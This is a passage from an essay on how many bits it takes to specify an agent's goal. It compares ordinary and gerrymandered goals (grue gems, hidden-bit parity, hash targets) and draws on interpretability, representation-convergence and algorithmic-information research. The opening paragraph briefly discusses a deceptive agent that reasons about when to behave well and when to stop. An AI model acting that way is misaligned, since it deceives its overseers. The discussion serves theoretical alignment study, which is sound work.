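The table assumes that an agent keeps its goal in one place, separate from its knowledge and its planning. Carlsmith doubts this, especially if an agent's pursuit of goals is what he calls "messy". He points out that a deceptive agent has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and that this reasoning may need its own parameters, which a comparison of goals alone would not count.

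A messy green-gem agent might have no utility function to edit. Its preference for green could consist of many habits, such as which mines it visits and which stalls it looks at first. Turning it into a grue-gem agent would require adding a date check to every habit that involves colour, but the habits could share one check, so each would need only a pointer to it. For a thousand habits, that comes to about 50,000 bits, hundreds of times the figure in the table but still a tiny part of the memory.

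*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how language models store goals. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four programming tasks. They found an encoding of the next task in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text. They could usually read this encoding before the model began to write code for the task. When they copied it into a run in a different programming language, the model generally carried out the same task with different code.

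So far this resembles Hubinger's separate goal, except that the model doesn't keep the encoding in a fixed store. Each time the model passes information from one word to a later one, it uses up one of the network's 64 layers, so it cannot carry a task forward this way through a long stretch of code. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps re-reading the task list in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains. To test this, they made a wider set of 250 heads read the task list from another prompt. The model switched to that prompt's task about 94 per cent of the time.

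This partly supports the assumption behind the table. The task description appears once, in the prompt, and the same heads can process whatever description is there. A grue-gem instruction would make the prompt a few words longer and would need no new heads. But these were short tasks spelled out in the prompt, and a final goal that an agent acquired through training might take quite a different form.

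In another experiment, described in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to find its way to a target square on a grid. Its internal activity contained only a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the target, and when the model reasoned about its route, the map gave way to information about the next move. A model that stores its goals this loosely might not retain the exact second of a switch. There is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, according to the same paper, so nobody can yet measure the length of a pointer in a real model and check it against the table.

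### Whether pointing is cheap

The pointer's length depends on the number of concepts in the world model. Fifty bits is enough to pick out one of 2^50 concepts, which is a generous figure. A trillion-parameter model with that many concepts would have more than a thousand per parameter, leaving far less than one bit to define each.

The limit comes from what a model can learn, not from how many concepts its neurons can keep apart. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that if at most k features are active at once in a layer, a number of neurons proportional to k² × log m is enough to store m features in a form that simple weighted sums can read. For a fixed k, doubling the number of features therefore adds only a fixed number of neurons. It also adds one bit to each pointer.

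A more realistic count can use the dictionaries of features that researchers extract from language models with sparse autoencoders. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), these dictionaries have grown from 4,096 features to as many as 34 million. Part of the growth comes from the method, because a larger dictionary may have entries for combinations such as "red circle", where a small one might have separate entries for red, blue, green, circle and square.

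With 34 million concepts, a pointer to one takes about 25 bits and a list of ten takes 230 to 250. An arbitrary subset of all the concepts takes 34 million bits, or about four megabytes, which fits easily. A goal can also assign a separate arbitrary verdict to each ordered pair of concepts. There are about 1.2 quadrillion such pairs, almost exactly 2^50, so this goal would be as long as the one in the last row of the table.

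Carlsmith also considers whether some concepts might be harder to point at than others. He imagines a database that lists simpler concepts first, with "pleasure" at position 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and the Japanese aesthetic idea of "wabi-sabi" at position 125,355, which takes 17. He is reluctant to rely on this picture because there would have to be some reason why a concept that is simple to store is also simple to look up.

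Experiments on retraining suggest that very little information can redirect a large model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze all the weights of a model with about 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to adjust 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. The model's score on a set of school-level maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers come to 208 bits, which describe the whole change to anyone who already has the original model and the matrices.

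Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to the results of full retraining. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same technique, training as few as one number, because a change with a very short description allows a tighter guarantee about performance on new problems.

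This experiment measures something close to conditional description length, but for a skill rather than a goal. The 13 numbers made the model better at a task it could already do fairly well. The result also depends on the method and the model. When the same model learned from worked answers instead of rewards, it reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers, and models from the Llama family improved much less with very small updates. The tests covered only maths. The 13 numbers have 2^208 possible settings, far more than the number of seconds at which a grue-gem agent might switch, but the fixed matrices determine what each setting does, so there may be no setting that produces a switch at a date.

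### Goals that reuse the agent's machinery

Hubinger's sum adds the complexity of the goal to the complexity of the rest of the agent as if the two had nothing in common. One objection to strong orthogonality is that goals often reuse concepts or procedures that the agent has for other reasons, which makes their descriptions shorter. An agent's goal is then not independent of how it thinks, because some pairings of mind and goal take fewer bits than others.

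For the world model m and the goal g, the objection can be put as a formula. Apart from a small correction, the complexity of the two together is

K(m, g) ≈ K(m) + K(g | m)

If the goal g shared no information with the world model m, K(g | m) would be K(g), the goal's length from scratch. Reusing the world model therefore saves K(g) − K(g | m) bits, a quantity called the mutual information between the goal and the world model. The saving is at most about K(g), since reuse cannot remove more bits than the goal's description contains.

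Given the world model, a goal built from familiar concepts can be described in a small fraction of its original length. By Carlsmith's first estimate, a concept such as honesty takes up to a million parameters, or 3.6 million bits at the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. A pointer to that concept in the world model takes only about 50 bits. So the objection is correct, and the goal and the world model can share a lot of information.

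Being given the world model makes much less difference to the comparison between green and grue. Both gem collectors reuse the model's concepts of a gem and of green, and the grue-gem agent also reuses its concepts of blue and the calendar. The grue-gem agent saves more bits because it would otherwise have more to define. The remaining difference between the two is at most 82 bits.

An agent could also reuse parts of its optimiser. If a planner had a built-in routine for counting green gems, the green-gem goal might take almost no bits, while the grue-gem goal would still take up to 132 bits plus its short instructions. The green-gem goal's advantage could not exceed that total, because the grue-gem goal never needs more.

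For an arbitrary selection from a million villages, reuse is unlikely to help at all. By the same count as before, fewer than one selection in five hundred can have a description at least ten bits shorter than a plain list, whatever machinery the agent has. The exceptions are selections that follow a pattern the agent already represents, such as the villages on odd-numbered roads.

The saving matters most when one goal uses concepts the agent has and another depends on a concept it lacks, because the second goal then has to include a definition. If the missing concept is as complex as honesty, the definition could add millions of bits, tens of thousands of times as many as the switch from green to blue.

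## Goals that turn on details the world model leaves out

An agent could want green gems that contain an even number of atoms. This goal is about as easy to state as the grue-gem goal, because a good world model already includes the concepts of a gem, an atom and an even number. But no jeweller's model includes whether a particular stone has an even number of atoms. A one-carat emerald contains about six billion trillion atoms, and whether that number is even changes whenever one atom rubs off, with no noticeable effect on the stone's colour, weight or price.

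The grue-gem goal needs at most 82 extra bits because it recombines facts already in the model. The even-atom goal, however, depends on a distinction that the model leaves out. To predict whether it will achieve this goal, the agent has to add that distinction to the model, along with any other details that affect how it changes, which makes the model longer.

### Coarse models that predict their own future

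Every practical world model groups together situations that differ in some detail. The theory of Markov chains shows when this doesn't make predictions worse. A Markov chain is a process that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A partition sorts the states into groups, and a coarse model records only which group the process is in.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses an example from mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell about weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. A nice day follows a quarter of rainy days and a quarter of snowy days, so a forecaster who lumps rain and snow together as "bad weather" can predict nice days as well as one who keeps them separate. Lumping rainy and nice days together as "no snow" works less well, because snow follows a quarter of rainy days but half of nice ones.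 A forecaster who knows only that there was no snow today could improve the forecast by looking up earlier days.

A partition is strongly lumpable if, for any two groups G and H, the probability of moving into H is the same from every state in G:

P(x → H) = P(y → H) for all states x and y in G

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the coarse model is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if its partition is strongly lumpable. When it is, today's group is enough to forecast tomorrow's. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that a lumped process is usually not a Markov chain, so under an arbitrary grouping, today's group will rarely be enough.

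### How a goal splits the groups

A lumpable model may still group together outcomes that the agent values differently. Bisimulation, an extension of lumpability to agents that act, rules this out. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both, and the same probabilities of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing by the standard of its goal.

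*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a household example. A model for washing dishes has to include where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but it can ignore the wallpaper. If a robot's goal were instead to have clean dishes only in kitchens whose wallpaper had an even number of flowers, its model would need one more bit per kitchen. The robot could count the flowers once and store whether the number is even, since wallpaper rarely changes.

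For any goal, one can find the smallest adequate model by splitting groups:

1. Start with the groups that predict the visible world.
2. Split any group whose states differ in reward.
3. Split any group whose states differ, for some action, in their probability of moving into another group.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing is left to split.

In a finite world the splitting has to stop, at the latest when every state is in its own group. The result is the coarsest refinement of the original model that predicts both the visible world and the goal. The grue-gem goal causes no splits if the model already sorts situations by colour and date. Other goals may cause a first split that leads to many more, and how many depends on how the world works.

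### The same goal in two worlds

Suppose a world has a visible state, either A or B, and m hidden bits, such as m coins in a sealed box with heads as 1 and tails as 0. At each step, the visible state moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, regardless of how the coins lie. The agent can also press a button to force a switch. This world has 2 × 2^m states, but a model with only A and B predicts the visible state as well as any larger model could.

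The agent's goal is now to be in state A with even parity or state B with odd parity. Parity is even if the number of 1s is even, and odd otherwise. The goal splits A into A-even and A-odd, and B into B-even and B-odd. Whether these four groups are enough depends on the hidden bits.

Suppose first that exactly one hidden bit flips at each step, so the parity always changes. If the agent leaves the button alone, the world moves from A-even to A-odd with probability 0.9 and to B-odd with probability 0.1, whichever string of bits is in the box. The model therefore needs only four states, and the goal adds one bit to what it has to track, no matter how many hidden bits there are.

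Suppose instead that a fixed, known permutation replaces each string of hidden bits with another, so that each string has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Shuffling the positions of the coins would not be enough, because the number of heads, and therefore the parity, would stay the same. The permutation takes the box through all 2^m strings before it returns to the start, and the parities along the way follow no useful pattern.

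An example with just two hidden bits is enough to show the difference. In the first world, the strings follow the cycle 00, 01, 11, 10, so one bit flips at a time. In the second, they follow the cycle 00, 11, 01, 10.

| Hidden bits now | Parities from now on, one flip per step | Parities from now on, scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | even, odd, even, odd | even, even, odd, odd |
| 11 | even, odd, even, odd | even, odd, odd, even |
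| 01 | odd, even, odd, even | odd, odd, even, even |
| 10 | odd, even, odd, even | odd, even, even, odd |

With one flip per step, 00 and 11 have the same parity now and at every later step, so the model can treat them as one state. With scrambling, no two strings have the same future, so the model has to distinguish all four, which makes eight states once it includes A and B.

With forty hidden bits there are about 1.1 trillion strings. Each further step the agent looks ahead splits each group roughly in half, and after about ninety steps the chance that even one pair of strings is still in the same group is less than one in a thousand. The model then needs all 2 × 2^40 states, or about 2.2 trillion, compared with four in the first world. The goal is worded identically in both worlds, so its oddity can't explain the difference.

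The agent needs only 41 bits to record which of 2.2 trillion states the world is in, but storing the rule may take far more. If the rule has no short formula, the agent has to store at least the sequence of parities around the cycle. At one bit per string, that sequence takes 137 gigabytes, or about 7 per cent of the memory of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier. With eighty hidden bits, it would take 150 billion terabytes. If the rule does have a short formula, as a cipher does, the agent needs to store only the formula and the current state.

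If fresh coin tosses set every hidden bit at each step, the next parity is even with probability one half whatever the present string, so four states suffice, as they do for the regular flips. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) describes a case in between, where a string of bits keeps its parity with some fixed probability and is otherwise random. Parity is then the only thing about the string that helps to predict the next one. It takes one bit to track, and in that world it isn't a gerrymandered category. A goal takes many bits to model when the hidden details determine whether the agent will succeed but no short summary of them does.

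### Models built for one purpose

One might object that an agent doesn't need to predict the whole visible world. If the parity agent can tailor its model to its goal, it has to track the hidden bits but can leave out many things that a green-gem agent needs.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) made this kind of tailoring precise. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates, which revise a state's estimated value using the immediate reward and the values of likely next states. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that such models can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity. Value equivalent models can also be coarser than bisimulation allows. According to *Universal Decision Learners* (2026), two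 states may have the same optimal value even though their rewards and likely successors differ.

Tailoring a world model to an agent's tasks helps less as the tasks multiply. Grimm shows that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect model is left. A thermostat can have a very narrow model, but a capable parity agent also has to earn money, repair its equipment and deal with people who want to open the box. It therefore needs much the same general model as a green-gem agent, plus the hidden bits. The green-gem agent can take on any number of ordinary tasks without needing those bits, because none of the tasks depends on them.

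Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, reach a similar conclusion about simulated worlds for testing AI agents. A simulator for a simple robot could include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but it needs only the variables that affect the robot, in enough detail to simulate how they change. In their framework, the outcomes that a simulator has to reproduce can include the robot's reward. If that reward depended on some quantum detail, the simulator would have to include that detail too.

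### Why most detail is useless at a distance

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why ordinary models can leave out so much. He describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, these summaries are far smaller than what they summarise, and many different kinds of mind will come to use the same ones.

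*Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear, whose overall rotation an observer can work out from any part of it. Once the observer knows the rotation, measuring how the metal rattles on one side does not help predict how it rattles on the other. In a discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth calls redundant information, such as the rotation, "more a property of the universe than of the observer". If that is right, the choice of categories is much less arbitrary than the symmetry between green and grue suggests.

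Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into two conditions on a latent, a variable that a model uses to explain its observations:

- Mediation: given the latent, the parts of the system are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: any one part is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and because molecular motion is chaotic, an observer who measures the molecules in one corner learns almost nothing about those in another beyond the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents make the same predictions about the parts, and one uses a latent that meets both conditions, then that latent can be worked out from the other agent's latents, provided those also explain how the parts are related. This is guaranteed only for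 latents that meet both conditions.

In the worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree, and anyone who knows the bias can predict the result with an average remaining uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. Whether the number of heads is even, however, thoroughly fails the redundancy condition. Unless the coin almost always lands on the same side, the parity of the first batch is useless for guessing the parity of the second, and nobody can be sure of a batch's parity without seeing all 1,000 tosses.

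Wentworth and Lorell also consider a Markov chain that runs for a long time. Its state may separate into a part that stays constant and a part that eventually depends very little on where it started. Only the constant part matters for predicting the distant future. A goal for the year 3000 needs no extra modelling if it depends on that part. If it depends on the other part, even a perfect description of the present helps little.

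The theorem applies only to agents that already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts. Its conditions usually hold only approximately, and they don't ensure that the latent is small. We need experiments to test whether real learners converge on the same distinctions.

### What separately trained models have in common

Most of the experiments concern the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

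A common test compares a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied this test and several others to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Larger models can look more alike by chance because they have wider layers, and more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions and measured how much similarity remained. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45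 on a global measure, which compares the whole arrangement of the pictures, but left it near 0.85 on the shared-neighbour test. The researchers concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with far more pictures. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pictures to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, two cars may be neighbours because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Two models trained on the same kind of data, whether images or text, still had overlaps of 35 to 62 per cent in the large collections. Six language models also agreed closely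 on fine distinctions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these findings conflict less than they seem to. A test that always uses ten neighbours requires finer agreement as the collection grows, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for chance can also remove more than it should. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues traced this change to properties of the individual models. They consider global convergence an open question.

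A goal stated in broad categories, such as cars, should therefore have a short description in almost any model of the everyday world. A goal about the exact pose of cars may need only a pointer in a model that learned from images but a whole definition in one that learned from text. It is less clear why models agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect this agreement anyway, so it may reflect what people photograph and write about as much as the structure of the world.

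Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained models to predict the effects of actions in five simulated control tasks, giving each model its visual input through a different image encoder. As training went on, models with transformer-based encoders generally became more alike, but one with ResNet, an older type of encoder, remained different from the others.

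The researchers then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter in between. One hybrid solved 90 per cent of maze tasks, while both originals solved all of them. On a harder task it solved 62 per cent, compared with 90 and 86 for the originals. When the first three layers came from a weaker predictor, success on the harder task fell to 2 per cent or zero. The better predictors evidently had enough in common for one to use the other's intermediate results, at least in these small simulations.

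Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other dictionaries. Removing features that nearly always reappeared harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. These unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The result fits the idea that the distinctions most useful for prediction are also the easiest to recover, but it can't show that different models learn the same features, because all 96 dictionaries describe a single model.

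### Extending the model or changing the world

A capable agent can revise the world model it started with. If aliens paid a jeweller to achieve the parity goal, the jeweller would buy a device to look inside the box. An agent that wanted to achieve the goal for its own sake could do the same, so the need for extra modelling doesn't count against strong orthogonality. The important question is how often an agent can restore the missing detail with a tolerable amount of resources.

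An agent that can sense the current parity and press the button before the step ends doesn't have to predict the hidden bits. It can switch the visible state whenever the combination is wrong. If it must choose its actions in advance, it does have to predict the bits. It can do this by reading all forty once and then applying the rule at each step, as long as the rule has a short formula or fits in memory.

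The reading has to be very accurate, because a single mistake reverses the parity. If a sensor misreads each bit independently with probability e, the agent gets the parity of m bits right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)^m) / 2

If an agent misreads each bit independently 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 72 per cent chance of correctly judging whether forty bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. For a thousand bits, it does practically no better than guessing. If the goal instead required most of the bits to be 1, these errors usually wouldn't change the agent's judgement of whether it had been met. The agent can improve its accuracy by reading the bits several times, but only if they don't change between readings.

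Changing the world may be easier than modelling it. The agent could open the box, turn every coin to tails and glue them all down. The parity would then stay even, and the agent would only have to keep the visible state at A. Its model would shrink back to two states, and the work of gluing would not grow with the number of years it pursued the goal. This works only if the agent can reach the hidden details and its goal allows interference, so it fails if the agent wants the right parity in a box that nobody has touched. Even with full access, a goal that required one exact string at a later date could be hard to achieve, because the agent might have to reverse a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.

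The agent that wants gems with an even number of atoms has little hope of counting the atoms in a natural emerald. If its goal sets no minimum size, it might one day build microscopic emeralds atom by atom, counting as it goes, and seal them in a vacuum. It would have no such option if its goal depended on whether the number of molecules moving upwards in the open atmosphere was even. A single litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so storing one bit for each would take about three billion terabytes, and collisions would make the record obsolete within a fraction of a microsecond. The agent could only assign a probability of one half to the number being even. If none of its actions could change that probability, the goal would give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

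Some agents can't extend their goals in this way at all. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If its designers gave it a parity sensor, its goal could be for the sensor to read "even", but a display jammed on that reading would meet the goal just as well.

An agent also needs a reason to extend its model. One that already wants the hidden bits to have a certain parity has a reason to buy the sensor. A learner whose model leaves out those bits has no such reason, and it has no concept of their current parity that a new goal could refer to.

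## Short goals that take long to evaluate or pursue

An agent may have a concept for everything its goal mentions but no practical way to pursue the goal. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so a goal that takes one line to state can require more computation than any computer could perform, while one that takes a million bits can require very little.

### The hash of the universe

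Yudkowsky gives an example of a hopeless goal: to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state, recorded in digital form, equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of 512 bits, called its hash. A laptop can hash a short file in about a microsecond. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, compares a hash to a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly.

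An agent that knows some physics and cryptography already has the concepts of SHA-512, a quantum state and the universe. If a pointer to each takes 50 bits, the goal takes about 150 bits, little more than the 132 bits of the longest grue-gem goal. But no agent inside the universe could evaluate the SHA-512 goal, because a full record of the universe would have to include the agent and the record itself. Even with such a record, the goal would be hard to achieve, because zero is only one of 2^512 possible hashes, or about 10^154. If the universe had passed through 10^43 states every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one of them hashed to zero would be less than 1 in 10^93.

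If aliens offered a fortune for each time the hash of the universe came out as zero, nobody would know how to earn it. Payment also wouldn't help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, another of Yudkowsky's examples, because that is a contradiction. His alien-payment test requires an agent only to match what a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, would achieve for payment. This standard is high for paperclips but practically zero for the hash of the universe, so an agent that achieves nothing toward the hash goal still meets it.

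If a goal is hard to evaluate, the aliens should pay into a sealed account that the recipient can't inspect until the end, so that the comparison is fair. Otherwise each payment tells the recipient whether an attempt worked, while an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake has to check that itself. This makes no difference with gems, since anyone can see what colour they are.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

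In *PHYS771 Lecture 8*, Aaronson defines a one-way function as one that is easy to compute but hard to invert. It is easy to compute if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², in the input length n. It is hard to invert if any method this fast, given the output for a random input, has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplication seems to work this way. Aaronson notes in his essay on complexity and philosophy that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the method taught in school, while the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps.

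A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. A pseudorandom function uses a seed to answer yes-or-no questions. Anyone with the seed can quickly compute any answer, but the answers look like coin tosses to everyone else.

A pseudorandom function can give a short description to a goal that looks arbitrary. Suppose an agent wants good harvests in every village for which a pseudorandom function with a particular 128-bit seed outputs "yes". This goal takes a few hundred bits to describe instead of a million, and the agent can check any village immediately. Someone who had only the list of chosen villages could not feasibly find the short description. Aaronson shows that an efficient learner also couldn't use the answers for some villages to predict the rest, because it could then tell the function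 from a random one, which by definition no efficient method can do. The obstacle is the computation required, since a modest number of examples would contain enough information to identify the seed.

All of this rests on unproved assumptions. One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do, and both require P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. As Aaronson points out, a proof of that conjecture wouldn't be enough, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while a cipher needs typical messages to be hard to decode.

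In December, benwr (2026) wrote in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problems have been proved hard in the way cryptography needs. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security officials warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Ben-Sasson, who runs a company that relies on hash functions, expects them to resist AI better than the more regular structures behind many newer systems. If someone found a shortcut through SHA-512, some hash goals would immediately become much easier to achieve, but their descriptions would stay the same length.

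### Gems with lucky serial numbers

An agent can achieve some hash goals by trial and error. Suppose a hash-gem agent wants green gems, each engraved with a different serial number whose SHA-512 hash starts with k zero bits, and it may choose the numbers itself. Each bit of a hash is 0 about half the time, so a given number succeeds with probability 1 in 2^k. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a suitable number is to try one after another, which takes 2^k trials on average. When k is large, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of needing more than 2^k trials to find one.

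The table compares one machine that tries a billion numbers a second with the worldwide Bitcoin network, which does similar work.

| Zero bits required (k) | Expected trials | One machine | Bitcoin network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | far less than a nanosecond |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | about a nanosecond |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years | 39 years |

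Changing k from 20 to 80 changes one character in the goal's text. The length in bits need not change, since 7 bits can specify any k up to 127. Checking a finished gem doesn't take longer either, because one hash is enough for any k. Almost all of the difference is in the search, which takes about 10^18 times as many trials.

Bitcoin, a digital currency, comes close to running the alien-payment test on this goal. Its network pays whoever first finds a number that gives a low enough hash under a relative of SHA-512. The difficulty of this puzzle rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). One unit of difficulty is about 2^32 trials, so each success takes around 6 × 10^23 trials on average, which corresponds to k = 79. The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every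 ten minutes, which implies about 10^21 trials a second.

People can meet the standard for k = 80 if someone pays them enough. They spend the money on more and faster machines, but they haven't found a better method than trial and error. An agent that wanted such serial numbers for their own sake would presumably build the same machines.

The grue-gem agent's goal is much easier to evaluate and pursue. To evaluate it, the agent looks at a gem and a calendar. To pursue it, the agent has to get green gems before t and blue ones after t, which are both ordinary problems. It also has to prepare for the change, for instance by stocking sapphires or blue dye in a warehouse outside the vault. Solving two problems instead of one might roughly double its planning time. If k were 20, requiring one more zero bit would also double the hash-gem agent's trials, and so would each additional bit after that.

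### Levin's measure

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a way to count length and running time together. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the formula for a string x:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is again a program for the universal machine U, and time(p) is the number of steps it runs. Each doubling of the running time counts as much as one extra bit of length.

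This exchange rate comes from a method of solving problems by running all possible programs in parallel. The method gives a program of length l a 1/2^l share of the time. If the program takes t steps to print a solution, the whole search takes about t × 2^l steps. The logarithm of this number is l + log₂ t, the quantity in Levin's formula.

To apply the measure to goals, let x be a plan that achieves the goal, and let the program contain the goal and a search for such a plan. All the agents share a world model and a general planner, so we can leave these out of the count. Suppose planning how to get one ordinary gem, or one good harvest, takes about a trillion (2^40) steps, and each hash takes about 4,000 (2^12). As before, the lengths use 50 bits per concept.

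| Goal | Length in bits | log₂ of steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green gems | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Green gems with serial numbers, k = 20 | 107 | 40 | 147 |
| Grue gems, switching at an arbitrary second | 132 | 41 | 173 |
| Green gems with serial numbers, k = 80 | 107 | 92 | 199 |
| Good harvests in half of a million villages, chosen arbitrarily | 1,000,000 | 59 | 1,000,059 |

Ranked by length alone, both hash goals come before the grue-gem goal. Under Levin's measure, a hash goal falls behind the grue-gem goal once k exceeds 54, so the one with k = 80 now comes after it. The trillion steps are an assumption, but a different figure would only shift this threshold.

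Hutter notes that the search behind this measure is impractical in its original form because its running time includes huge constant factors. Hutter also notes that the search needs a fast way to verify solutions, and there is none for a goal defined by the hash of the universe.

Levin's exchange rate also suits a blind search through programs better than an agent that already has its goal. The grue-gem agent stores its 82 extra bits once, in about ten bytes of memory, while the hash-gem agent with k = 80 needs about 10^24 trials for every gem. The village goal ranks last by a huge margin, yet an aid agency with a spreadsheet could start on it tomorrow. For an agent that already has its goal, combining memory and running time into one score hides the difference that matters most, so it makes more sense to measure them separately.

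### What makes a goal easy to search for

The village goal is easy to pursue because it splits into parts. A good harvest in one village mostly doesn't depend on harvests elsewhere, so the agent can solve half a million small problems one at a time. Splitting can help with hashes too. Suppose each gem needed four serial numbers, each with a hash that starts with 20 zero bits. That is 80 zero bits in total, but the agent can find the four numbers separately, in about 4.2 million trials. Finding one number with a hash that starts with 80 zero bits would take about 300 quadrillion times as many trials.

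Partial credit can also make a search easier, if it shows which changes lead closer to the goal. A silent combination lock with ten dials has 10 billion settings, and a thief may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs to try at most a hundred positions.

A goal may reward near misses even when they give no clue about how to do better. Suppose the hash-gem agent valued a gem by the number of zeros at the start of its hash, up to 80. After a million trials, its best gem would have about 20, a quarter of the maximum. This scoring would let the agent get more value from a modest search, but it would not help the agent reach 80. Even a serial number whose hash starts with 79 zeros would not help it find one with 80, because changing one digit scrambles the whole hash.

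Agents also save time by storing rules of thumb, which work when the world has patterns. An experienced jeweller knows which mines produce good emeralds and which dealers overcharge. The grue-gem agent can use that knowledge until t, and similar knowledge about sapphires afterwards. In general, an agent whose goal is made from ordinary categories can use the rules of thumb for those categories. No comparable rule is known for picking serial numbers with the right hash, which is partly why hash functions are useful.

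Some goals in natural categories are also hard to pursue. Aaronson retells a point about the search for mathematical proofs from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, but to find a thousand-symbol proof by brute force, it might have to go through 2^1000 candidates, and the stars would burn out long before it finished. Mathematicians find longer proofs than that because they recognise patterns and can prove intermediate results. Finding a proof is not a gerrymandered goal, but it may be far less tractable than finding grue gems. Whether a goal groups unrelated things is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

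### The price of switching goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that an agent needs a lot of computation to be able to switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He distinguishes this orthogonality at run time from orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an agent for any given goal.

An agent with full run-time orthogonality has the same separate parts as Hubinger's simplified agent, so its designers can replace the goal without changing anything else. But the agent has to plan every decision from scratch. If it plans eight steps ahead with ten options at each step, it has to compare 100 million sequences of actions before every move.

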